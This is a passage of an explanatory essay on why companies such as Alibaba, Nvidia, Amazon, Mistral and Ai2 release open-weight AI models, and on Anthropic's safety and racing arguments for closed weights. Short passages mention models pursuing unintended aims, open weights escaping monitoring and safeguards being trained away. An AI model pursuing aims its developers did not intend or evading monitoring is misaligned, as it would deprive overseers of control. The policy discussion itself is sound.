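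The new licence protects the two businesses in which Alibaba would lose most if competitors used its model for free. These are hosting and what the licence calls an "AI Work Assistant", mainly software for coding and office work, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. 虎嗅's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that translation tools and shopping services are exempt. The $50 million threshold counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so it applies to rival clouds such as ByteDance's and Baidu's. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, falls below it, with revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. Under these terms, Alibaba can expect a larger share of the computing sold to run its free model, or a payment from whoever sells the rest.

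Flash-Next, a preview of the design for Qwen4, has stricter terms even though it is much smaller. Constantin (2026) explains in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the model activates only 6 billion parameters per token and suits chips with little memory. Alibaba may have dropped the threshold because even a small host could run such a model cheaply enough to undercut the company. The 27-billion-parameter model, which runs on a good home graphics card, still has no such conditions. Its users were unlikely to rent many machines anyway, but they may come to prefer Qwen.

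Since 2018 MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have all tightened their licences because cloud companies were hosting their free software without paying for it. Alibaba needs similar protection from other cloud companies, which is unusual because it is a cloud company itself.

### Nvidia and Nemotron

Nvidia has less need for such terms because it earns money whichever company hosts a model, as long as the host uses Nvidia chips. It also publishes more than Alibaba does. It released the weights of its Nemotron 3 models, along with the training software, the recipes, and the training data it had the right to redistribute. Other developers can use these to train their own models, and many of them will need Nvidia chips to do so. Openness about data can also win customers. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, as saying that people want to know what data went into a model,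 especially in fields such as healthcare and government.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, gave three reasons for building open models. By training them, Nvidia learns what its future chips will need. Publishing them spreads AI to companies and countries that could not build their own. And specialised fields such as biology and robotics need models that the makers of general chatbots are unlikely to supply.

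The first reason explains why Nvidia trains models but not why it gives them away. A large training run can reveal a bottleneck in time for engineers to fix it in the next chip, but Nvidia would learn as much from a model it kept private. The other two reasons apply only if Nvidia shares its models, and both are versions of the complement argument. For example, a drug company that adapts a free biology model needs chips to do it.

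Nvidia also pays for open models to avoid depending on a few very large customers. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, three direct customers provided 54% of its revenue, 鲍 (2026) reports in *英伟达开源战略升级*. Some of these may be server makers or distributors buying for many others, but relying on large customers is still a risk because Amazon and Google design their own AI chips. Designing a chip makes much more sense for a company that runs a few models on an enormous scale than for a bank or a hospital that has adapted an open model. If thousands of such smaller customers buy computing, Nvidia depends less on any one of them. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, considers this Nvidia's main financial interest in open models.

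*Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Amanda Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid $6 billion to license the technology of Poolside, an AI start-up, and hire about 100 of its engineers. If Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs, it needs $8.6 billion of extra sales to recover that, or about 4% of the roughly $216 billion it sold in the financial year to January 2026. Open models could plausibly add that much over several years, but nobody can observe how many chips Nvidia would have sold without them. While chips are scarce, it can sell nearly all it makes anyway. The benefit should be larger when supply catches up, and *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the price of renting chips in Asia has begun to fall.

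A free model also has to be good enough for companies to build products on it. By the end of 2026, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia released in June, was not good enough for difficult coding. It solved 4.1% of the tasks in a coding test that Amazon (2026) published to promote its own open model, Ergo, which solved 65.4%. Amazon had an interest in that result, but Nemotron also scored far below Ergo, 3.0 to 70.0, on AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work. In August, Nvidia was planning a Nemotron 4 with at least a trillion weights, about twice as many as Ultra, at a cost of billions of dollars. In early December, it introduced a version called Nemotron 4 Super.

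### Amazon's Ergo

In December 2025 Amazon (2025) was promoting its closed Nova 2 models and a service that let companies mix their own data into Nova's training. It released no further Nova model over the following year. On 1 December 2026 it published the weights of Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them active, meant for programming and long office tasks.

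Peter DeSantis leads the Amazon unit responsible for AGI, but he gave commercial reasons for Ergo. According to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), he said customers wanted the control that comes with holding the weights. Most of the open models good enough for their work came from a few Chinese companies, and customers worried about security, new regulations and whether the models would remain available. Amazon meant Ergo to give them a competitive American model.

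Amazon compared Ergo with other models on twelve tests, six of which appear below. GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's open model, and the last two columns show closed models. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Muse Spark Open | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
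| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long programming tasks) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 5.1 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 |

Ergo was the best open model on all three of Amazon's private tests but only one of the nine public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best on the other eight. Amazon considers its private tests the most objective because it kept their data out of Ergo's training. That prevents Ergo from memorising the answers, but the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon's engineers may have trained Ergo for similar work. Moonshot may also have trained Kimi with the public tests in mind. A buyer has good reason to treat the two models as roughly comparable and try both.

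Ergo's clearest advantage over the best closed models is its price. On AI SWE, it cost $1.41 per attempt, compared with $1.58 for Kimi and, by Amazon's account, about ten times as much as Ergo for Opus 5.5. Ergo fails more often than Opus, however, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) advises buyers to count the cost of retries and human review. If a customer can repeat a failed task until it succeeds, the calculation is:

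> Cost per success = (cost per attempt + failure rate × cost of dealing with a failure) ÷ success rate

Counting only the cost of the attempts, including failed ones, a solved task costs $2.16 with Ergo, $2.70 with Kimi and about $16.50 with Opus. But if each failure also takes more than about $40 of an engineer's time to find and sort out, Opus becomes cheaper than Ergo. Ergo therefore suits work that software can check.

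Training Ergo was probably affordable for Amazon. Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo*, reports that the company built its training system from scratch in 11 months and estimates that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as efficient as Kimi K2's on code. If Amazon used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, and its chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3, pretraining cost around $18 million. If that was the same share of research computing spending as Denain and Wu found at other developers, the total would be between $78 million and $183 million, before salaries. At a 30% profit margin, Amazon would recover the higher figure with $610 million in extra cloud sales, less than 0.5% of its roughly $129 billion in cloud sales in 2025.

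Amazon can also expect to host much of Ergo's use. At one byte per weight, the model needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, or at least 14 chips with 80 GB each, and LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) predicts that customers will find it hard to run on their own premises. Other companies that host Ergo need a separate agreement with Amazon once their corporate group's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Amazon has also tuned Ergo for its own Trainium chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo's fastest mode, which produces 2,200 tokens a second, needs a new Amazon chip and was still in limited preview at launch. For most customers, the control that DeSantis promised means they can leave Amazon's cloud if they have to, but staying is faster and easier.

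Ergo has two advantages for Amazon over simply hosting other companies' open models. Amazon owes nobody a share of its sales of Ergo, while Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of what large hosts earn from K3. Customers who run Ergo on Trainium chips also reduce Amazon's need to buy from Nvidia. An open model from Amazon may therefore lead to fewer sales of Nvidia chips than Huang's argument for open models suggests.

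The release could also reduce Amazon's revenue, because Amazon sells access to Claude as well. A customer who moves a task from Opus 5.5 to Ergo pays about a tenth as much for each attempt. Amazon presumably passes part of its Claude revenue to Anthropic, so it loses less than the customer saves. It gains if low prices lead customers to automate work they would not have given to Claude. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon's own engineers use both Claude and Ergo, and choose Ergo when time and cost matter most.

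### Whether enough companies have a reason to pay

Lambert and others object that few businesses have a monetary reason to build open models, and that even fewer will as training costs rise. Alibaba, Nvidia and Amazon do have such a reason because they are among the world's largest sellers of computing.

Suppose that ten cloud companies in the invented example share the extra $1 billion of spending equally. Each makes $30 million in profit. Together they make $300 million, three times what the model cost to develop, but none of them would spend $100 million to earn $30 million, and each does best if another company pays. So an open model can be worth far more to the industry than it costs and still find no sponsor. A company is likely to pay only if it is large enough to capture much of the benefit itself.

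A revenue gate is one way around this problem, because it makes other hosts contribute. Alibaba and Amazon both apply one to their largest open models, which suggests that neither expects extra computing sales to be enough of a return if rivals can host the models for free. The objection is therefore strongest against releasing the largest models unconditionally and weak against releasing small ones, which cost little to train. Alibaba still releases some small models under Apache 2.0.

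All three companies can still afford open models despite rising costs. Amazon probably spends very little on Ergo compared with its cloud sales. Nvidia probably spends much more, and its return is the hardest to measure, so an executive looking for savings could easily cut that spending.

Nvidia may soon spend less on open models. *Jensen Huang or Not, NVIDIA Is Still the One to Beat* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Lambert thinks Nvidia's financial interest in open models is unchanged, but he considers the spending one of Huang's personal bets and expects much of it to stop while the company concentrates on delivering chips. Nvidia introduced Nemotron 4 Super three weeks after Huang left, but it must have been preparing that release for months. Whether it publishes the trillion-weight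 version will be better evidence of its plans.

### If a sponsor stops

If one of these companies stopped publishing models, people could keep using its existing ones, but those would soon fall behind newer ones. For example, Ergo solves 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 4.8, one of the best closed models of the previous generation, solves 41%. Users can improve an old model by fine-tuning it, but few can afford to pretrain a new one.

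If Alibaba stopped releasing open models, the developers of the 300,000 models based on Qwen would eventually have to start again from someone else's base model. If Nvidia stopped, researchers and smaller developers would no longer get new training data and recipes from a company that can afford to produce them on a large scale. People who want the most capable open model would lose less, since Nemotron 3 Ultra is far behind the leaders. If Amazon stopped, customers who want an American model would still have Muse Spark Open and Inkling, though both did worse than Ergo on Amazon's coding test.

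A sponsor is more likely to tighten its terms than to stop supporting open models. Alibaba tightened its terms with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 13 days after it opened Qwen3.8-Max. Customers who build on an open model can rely on the licence of the version they have, but the next version may come with different terms.

Some developers might manage without a sponsor of this kind. The cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot that gives DigitalOcean help running the models and early access to the next one. Z.ai earned 724 million yuan in 2025, almost three quarters of it from installing models on customers' own machines. 虎嗅 reports that when Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026, usage still rose by 400%, even though Z.ai gives away the weights of its main models. But Z.ai's research computing alone cost several times its revenue in the first half of 2025,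 and no developer has yet reported significant income from licence agreements with hosts.

Lambert sees the most promise in companies that want to own a model and train it further on their own data, though he says nobody knows how large that market will be. Amazon hopes to attract these companies with Ergo. If enough of them pay for training and support, a developer could finance open models without owning a cloud or chip business.

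## Mistral and Ai2, and the case for wider access

Mistral, a start-up in Paris, already sells to businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own systems and adapt it to their own data. Amazon hopes to win the same kind of customer with Ergo. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models with the data and code used to make them, so that researchers can study how training shapes a model. Both Mistral and Ai2 justify openness by pointing to what other people can do with the models.

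### What Mistral opened and what it kept

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Its license terms have since varied so much that systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* advises against calling the company's models "open source" as a group. The table shows the main changes.

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
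| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed | API |
| May 2024 | Codestral, for programming | Open | No commercial use without a separate licence |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Open | Research only, paid licence for businesses |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | API or paid installation |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
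| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Open | Modified MIT |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Open | Companies that host models need a licence |

In 2024 Mistral gave away its smaller models and charged businesses for its best ones. It departed from this practice when it released Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. By then Chinese companies were giving away models at least as good, so Mistral probably had little to gain by charging for access to the weights.

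Mistral then tightened its terms again. In March 2026 Mistral (2026) presented Small 4's Apache licence as part of its "commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI". Six weeks later it released the more expensive Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 model card*. Mistral's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to companies with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month. Under those terms, a large carmaker would need Mistral's permission to use Medium 3.5 even internally.

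Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that its licence lets anyone run the model internally or build it into a product for free. A company that sells access to models through an API must pay for a separate licence for any commercial use, however small, whereas Moonshot exempts hosts with revenue below $20 million. The licence is unclear about products that let customers write their own prompts, because it does not define how much control customers must have over the inputs before the seller counts as a host.

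Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. In between, developers, security specialists and government authorities tested the model, and Mistral continued training it with reinforcement learning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that this training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. During the preview, Mistral also noticed that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems. Mistral reports that the released version refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, and it plans to improve the safeguards over the following months. Copies of the weights downloaded before then will lack those improvements.

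### How Mistral earns money

Mistral charges for help using its models. Its products include AI agents, software for building applications, training on a customer's data, and computing in its own data centres. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists subscriptions at $14.99 a month for one person and $24.99 per user for teams. Mistral says in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it has more than 125 large businesses as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the chip-equipment maker ASML. ASML also led an earlier funding round, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a company with no stake in Mistral.

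Investors still fund much of Mistral's growth. In September 2026, the company raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung. The round nearly doubled its valuation to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral gave no revenue or profit figures when it announced the round.

Training Large 4 would have used little of that money. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the run took about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, though later accounts give 3,800. That is 5.5 to 5.9 million chip-hours. If these newer chips rent for $3 to $5 an hour, the run cost $16 million to $29 million, less than 1% of what Mistral raised. At the shares Denain and Wu found elsewhere, the research computing behind the model would have cost $70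 million to $300 million.

Customers who want the most capable model have better choices. Large 4 scored 26 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, against 32 for both DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. It is more competitive in programming, where it slightly leads those two Chinese models on some tests, but it scored 19.7% on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 46% for Opus. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls Large 4 "mid-pack".

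Mistral therefore sells control. In July Mensch urged companies to choose open models, warning that closed suppliers keep customers' data and compete with those customers. Stan (2026) notes in *Mistral CEO* that this advice leads customers to Mistral. The concern about data is reasonable, but a supplier can address it without publishing its weights. Under Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms*, the company has no access to a customer's data when its software runs on the customer's machines or a cloud provider's. It could install a closed model in the same way. Publishing the weights also protects customers if Mistral raises its prices or another company buys it, because they can keep running the version they have.

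Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* (2026) finds that running Mistral's Large 3 or Small 4 on a rented cluster usually costs more per token than using Mistral's API. Spheron rents out chips and would gain from the opposite result, which makes the finding more credible. This price difference helps explain how Mistral can give away a model and still sell access to it.

### What Olmo adds to the weights

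Like most developers of open-weight models, Mistral keeps its training data private. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information about the model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. In *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe calls weights "only a shallow snapshot" of how a developer trained a model.

In November 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, with its training data, its code and snapshots of the model from each stage of training. Researchers can use these to investigate questions they could not settle from the final weights alone, such as whether the model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Outsiders could not settle that question for Llama 4 because Meta kept its training data private, whereas anyone can search Olmo's. GeekWire reports that Ai2's tool OlmoTrace also links steps in the model's reasoning to the training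 text that influenced them.

The same problem affects research on reinforcement learning. If a model gets better at mathematics after this training, it may have learned to reason, or the training may have brought out solutions it had already memorised. Ai2 made Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. According to the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, researchers can use it to measure the effect of reinforcement learning without leaked answers distorting the result.

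Snapshots let researchers study what happens during training. In 2025 a team led by Jacob Springer at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether more pretraining always gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. The team applied the same fine-tuning to snapshots from several points in the training of an earlier Olmo model with one billion weights. The snapshot trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers argue that long pretraining makes a model's abilities easier to disrupt when its weights change again. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it matters for cost because developers now train fairly small models on tens of trillions of tokens. If only the final weights had been available, the team would have had to pay to pretrain a model to make the comparison.

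Olmo is cheap to train by industry standards. *Olmo 3*, a summary of Ai2's technical report, puts training for the 32-billion-parameter version at about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, including nine days of post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $2.75 million, half of DeepSeek's figure for V3. An updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. DeepSeek's R1, which has 21 times as many parameters, scored 79.8% in DeepSeek's own test about 11 months earlier.

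Olmo has been about one generation behind weights-only models of similar size. In early 2025, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 had higher average scores than Olmo 2, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs*. Olmo 3 overtook both but only narrowed the gap with Qwen3, which Alibaba had already released.

In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, which replaces three quarters of the standard attention layers with layers that need less computation. Bowling (2026) reports in *AI2's OLMo Hybrid Trains on Half the Data* that the 7-billion-weight model matched its predecessor's accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens. In October 2026 Ai2 released new software for training large mixture-of-experts models. Olmo 3 did not use this design, though the leading open models do.

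Ai2 needs sponsors, though it does not need Olmo to earn a return. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open AI for science. If final runs take the same share of research computing at Ai2 as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the computing to develop a model like Olmo 3 costs $12 million to $29 million. An award of this size could therefore support several such models, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a model the size of Kimi K3.

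### Apertus

Public institutions in Switzerland have done something similar. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, data and training recipes. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July 2026. The larger of the two original models has 70 billion weights. *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and that 40% of the data was not in English.

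Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, nearly twice as many as V3. That would cost about $10 million at the speed and price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Olmo 3 nevertheless did better than Apertus at reasoning, comprehension and long texts, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Training on so many languages may have left Apertus weaker in English. Most tests of these abilities are in English, so they are a poor measure of how well it handles Romansh.

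### The case for access

Suppose a Swiss hospital wants AI to summarise consultations in Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. The recordings are confidential, so the hospital would rather not send them to an outside company. No large developer can expect to earn much from the language, so the hospital may have to pay a university to improve a model's Romansh. A foreign supplier could withdraw the model, or its government could order it to stop serving Swiss customers. Before doctors rely on the summaries, someone other than the seller has to test the model and be able to test the same version again if a patient comes to harm.

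A closed supplier could agree to each of these things in a contract, but the hospital would then need that supplier's cooperation for as long as it used the model. With open weights, the hospital can keep the data on its own machines, pay whoever it likes to adapt the model, and preserve the exact version that the doctors approved. With Olmo and Apertus, the university can also see how much Romansh the training data contained. None of this requires the developer to be interested in Romansh or to know about the hospital.

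*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, describes two similar projects already under way. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla presents both as examples of open AI, but the broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Those speakers had control because they held their own model and data, and they would have given some of it up by publishing everything, as Ai2 does.

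The national-independence argument for open weights also needs qualifying. Mistral trains its models in its own European data centres, but on American chips. Samsung, BlackRock and Nvidia are among its investors, and the French government has only an indirect stake, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). Open weights protect a country well against suddenly losing access to a model, but they do much less to help it obtain the next one, which still requires chips and a developer willing to publish the weights.

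### Who can run the models

Small models give people this independence cheaply. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 takes up 16 GB when compressed to half a byte per weight, so it fits on a good home graphics card. But smaller models are less capable. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best model for a single server was ten points below the top score on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best model for a single chip was 23 points below.

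Large 4 runs on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or on four if the model is compressed. Renting four at $3 an hour each would cost about $105,000 a year. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, the same money buys 50 billion tokens, or 137 million a day. A bank or a ministry can afford the chips and may think privacy is worth the extra cost, but a small hospital would more likely pay another company to host the model.

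Large 4's licence weakens Mistral's argument for customers who rely on a host. They are independent of Mistral only if they can move to another host, and every commercial host needs Mistral's permission. That includes European cloud companies, which some governments would prefer to use. A large bank with its own machines gets nearly all the control that Mistral advertises, but a small organisation that needs a host still depends on whom Mistral chooses to license. Large 3 and Small 4 don't have this problem because they are under Apache 2.0.

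### What developers report

Having the hardware is often not enough. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production, meaning regular use in a working product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The survey also asked about the difficulties of using open models, and 1,411 developers answered. The main results were:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
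|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulty | 12% |

Mozilla attributes the production gap to tooling rather than budgets. Among the 954 professional developers it compared, those at larger companies were more successful at getting closed models into production, but company size made little difference for open ones. If money were the main obstacle, larger companies should have done better with both. Developers who had given up on open models complained no more about cost than those who still used them, but they complained more about the work of keeping the models running.

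Yet cost tops the list. Both findings can be true if computing is expensive for everyone but people quit because of maintenance. Comparing those who left with those who stayed also misses anyone who never started because of the price. The order of the first few difficulties is not reliable, since even a random sample of this size has a margin of error of more than two points.

The second row complicates the access argument, because privacy is supposed to be an advantage of open models. A company that runs a model itself keeps its data in-house but also has to secure the system and prove that it meets the rules. Mozilla notes that closed services usually come with security and health-privacy compliance already arranged. In South Asia, 39% of developers named this difficulty. Mistral can charge for help with most of the difficulties listed, which is a large part of how it earns money from free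 models. Users of Olmo have to do the work themselves or hire someone.

The survey cannot establish that openness causes the 12-point gap. Developers can easily try a free model, so more of their experiments with open models may never have been meant for production. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology, though this result does little to support its cause. The larger problem is that the respondents were developers, not the hospitals or language communities that access is meant to help, and only 39 of them were in Oceania. The regional breakdown has no row for Africa, so it cannot show what stops people from building more tools like the one the cassava farmers use.

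## Why Anthropic keeps its weights closed

Mistral and Ai2 want people to have their own copies of the models they depend on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but it has not released the weights of any of its models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, worries that nobody can supervise or withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public. He also wants AI developers to slow down, and a company can do that more easily when its rivals are well behind.

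### What Amodei has said about open weights

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 a few days after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei called for stricter limits on chip sales to China. He did not object to the release of R1's weights. He described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers" and criticized the government they answer to.

Amodei had to be more explicit in July 2026, when Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that declined to sign the industry letter defending open-weight models. Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July, Anthropic published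 a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. He argues that open weights make no difference to this threat, since the most dangerous model may be one that a state secretly trains for its own army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems and pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may increase these risks, because developers can hardly monitor them and can't withdraw them after release. But he sees no use in banning American businesses from running them, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the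 attackers.

Amodei proposes three other measures: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would apply to both open and closed models but would probably block more open ones. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitor its users, but an open developer would have to show that the model is acceptable even after someone has trained its safeguards away. He hopes training dangerous abilities into separate, removable modules will help. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

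In his post, Amodei explains why open weights can be riskier in general, but he does not say outright why Anthropic withholds Claude's. The obvious inference is that the risk he describes applies to Claude models because they are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic also depends on selling access to Claude, and any cloud company could undercut it if the weights were public. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favour keeping the weights closed, as they did for OpenAI after GPT-3.

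Anthropic's old models help separate the two motives. Open models long ago overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, so publishing its weights would add almost no danger. By Amodei's own standard, publishing them would be a public good. Anthropic could reply that the weights might reveal some of its methods or help attackers find weaknesses in newer Claude models. Those concerns are reasonable, but Amodei doesn't raise them in his post. The safety argument is therefore a better explanation for keeping Anthropic's best models closed than for keeping all of them closed.

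### Why a worried company builds frontier models

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic should build these models despite their dangers, because abstaining would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He believes that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that Anthropic can influence how other developers do it.

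Amodei calls this influence a "Race to the Top" and explains it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that competitors can adopt them. It also tries to make responsible conduct an advantage in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

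Amodei admits that the strategy conflicts with itself, because being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he finds even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

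Amodei can point to candidates and competitors who responded, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. The strategy requires Anthropic to publish its safety research but not its weights, and it gives the company a reason to keep them closed, because rivals could use them to catch up.

### The racing argument

Nick Bostrom explained the theory behind that reason in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the gaps between them are smaller. A developer that is only slightly ahead can't stop to make its system safe without losing the lead.

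Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that takes six months, which a developer can finish only after the rest of the system works. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead can do it only by letting a less careful rival overtake it. Safety measures that make a system slower create the same problem, because a developer that accepts the handicap may lose a close race.

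Openness also increases the number of developers near the frontier, and one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each of *n* developers independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards.

> Chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − 0.9^*n*

With two developers the chance is 19%, and with ten it is 65%.

Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the near term, and that a lab might publish early work and close later, much as Sutskever had suggested to OpenAI's founders in 2016. But he saw a drawback in keeping that option, because people can't rely on a lab to share advanced AI if it is free to change its mind. He also thought labs should share safety techniques, which is roughly what Anthropic does.

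His paper is mainly about algorithms and code, which differ somewhat from weights. A rival that downloaded Claude's weights would get a working model that it could fine-tune or use in its own research, but it would not learn how Anthropic trained the model. DeepSeek's papers help other developers build their own next model as well as copy DeepSeek's current one. By the racing argument, publishing methods can therefore do more lasting damage to a lab's lead than publishing weights.

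Closed weights have not given Anthropic much of a lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. None of these companies could count on finishing Bostrom's six months of safety work before an American rival caught up. Publishing Claude's weights would presumably make the race even closer, but keeping them private doesn't stop competitors from making the same discoveries or hiring each other's researchers.

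### Concentrated power and outside scrutiny

The main reply to the racing argument is that a large lead is itself dangerous. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, saying that if everyone had AI powers, no small group could have "AI superpower". Zuckerberg made a similar case in his essay on the balance of power. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a few people will control the future, but he doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another safe, because nothing guarantees that any of them will serve people. Systems built from the same published design may also share the same flaw. Open-weight models could have this problem, since many already derive from Alibaba's Qwen.

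Other critics object to Anthropic in particular having so much influence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a critic who accused Anthropic of using its top model for frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same. To slow self-improvement, the critic proposed instead that the leading lab should not use its best model for this research, but that everyone else should be able to.

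Under the proposed rule, a lab in second place could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, so the frontier could move, contrary to the critic's argument that it would stand still by definition. The rule would still spread power more evenly than Anthropic's does. Amodei answers that governments should set the rules for everybody, though Anthropic decides for itself until they do.

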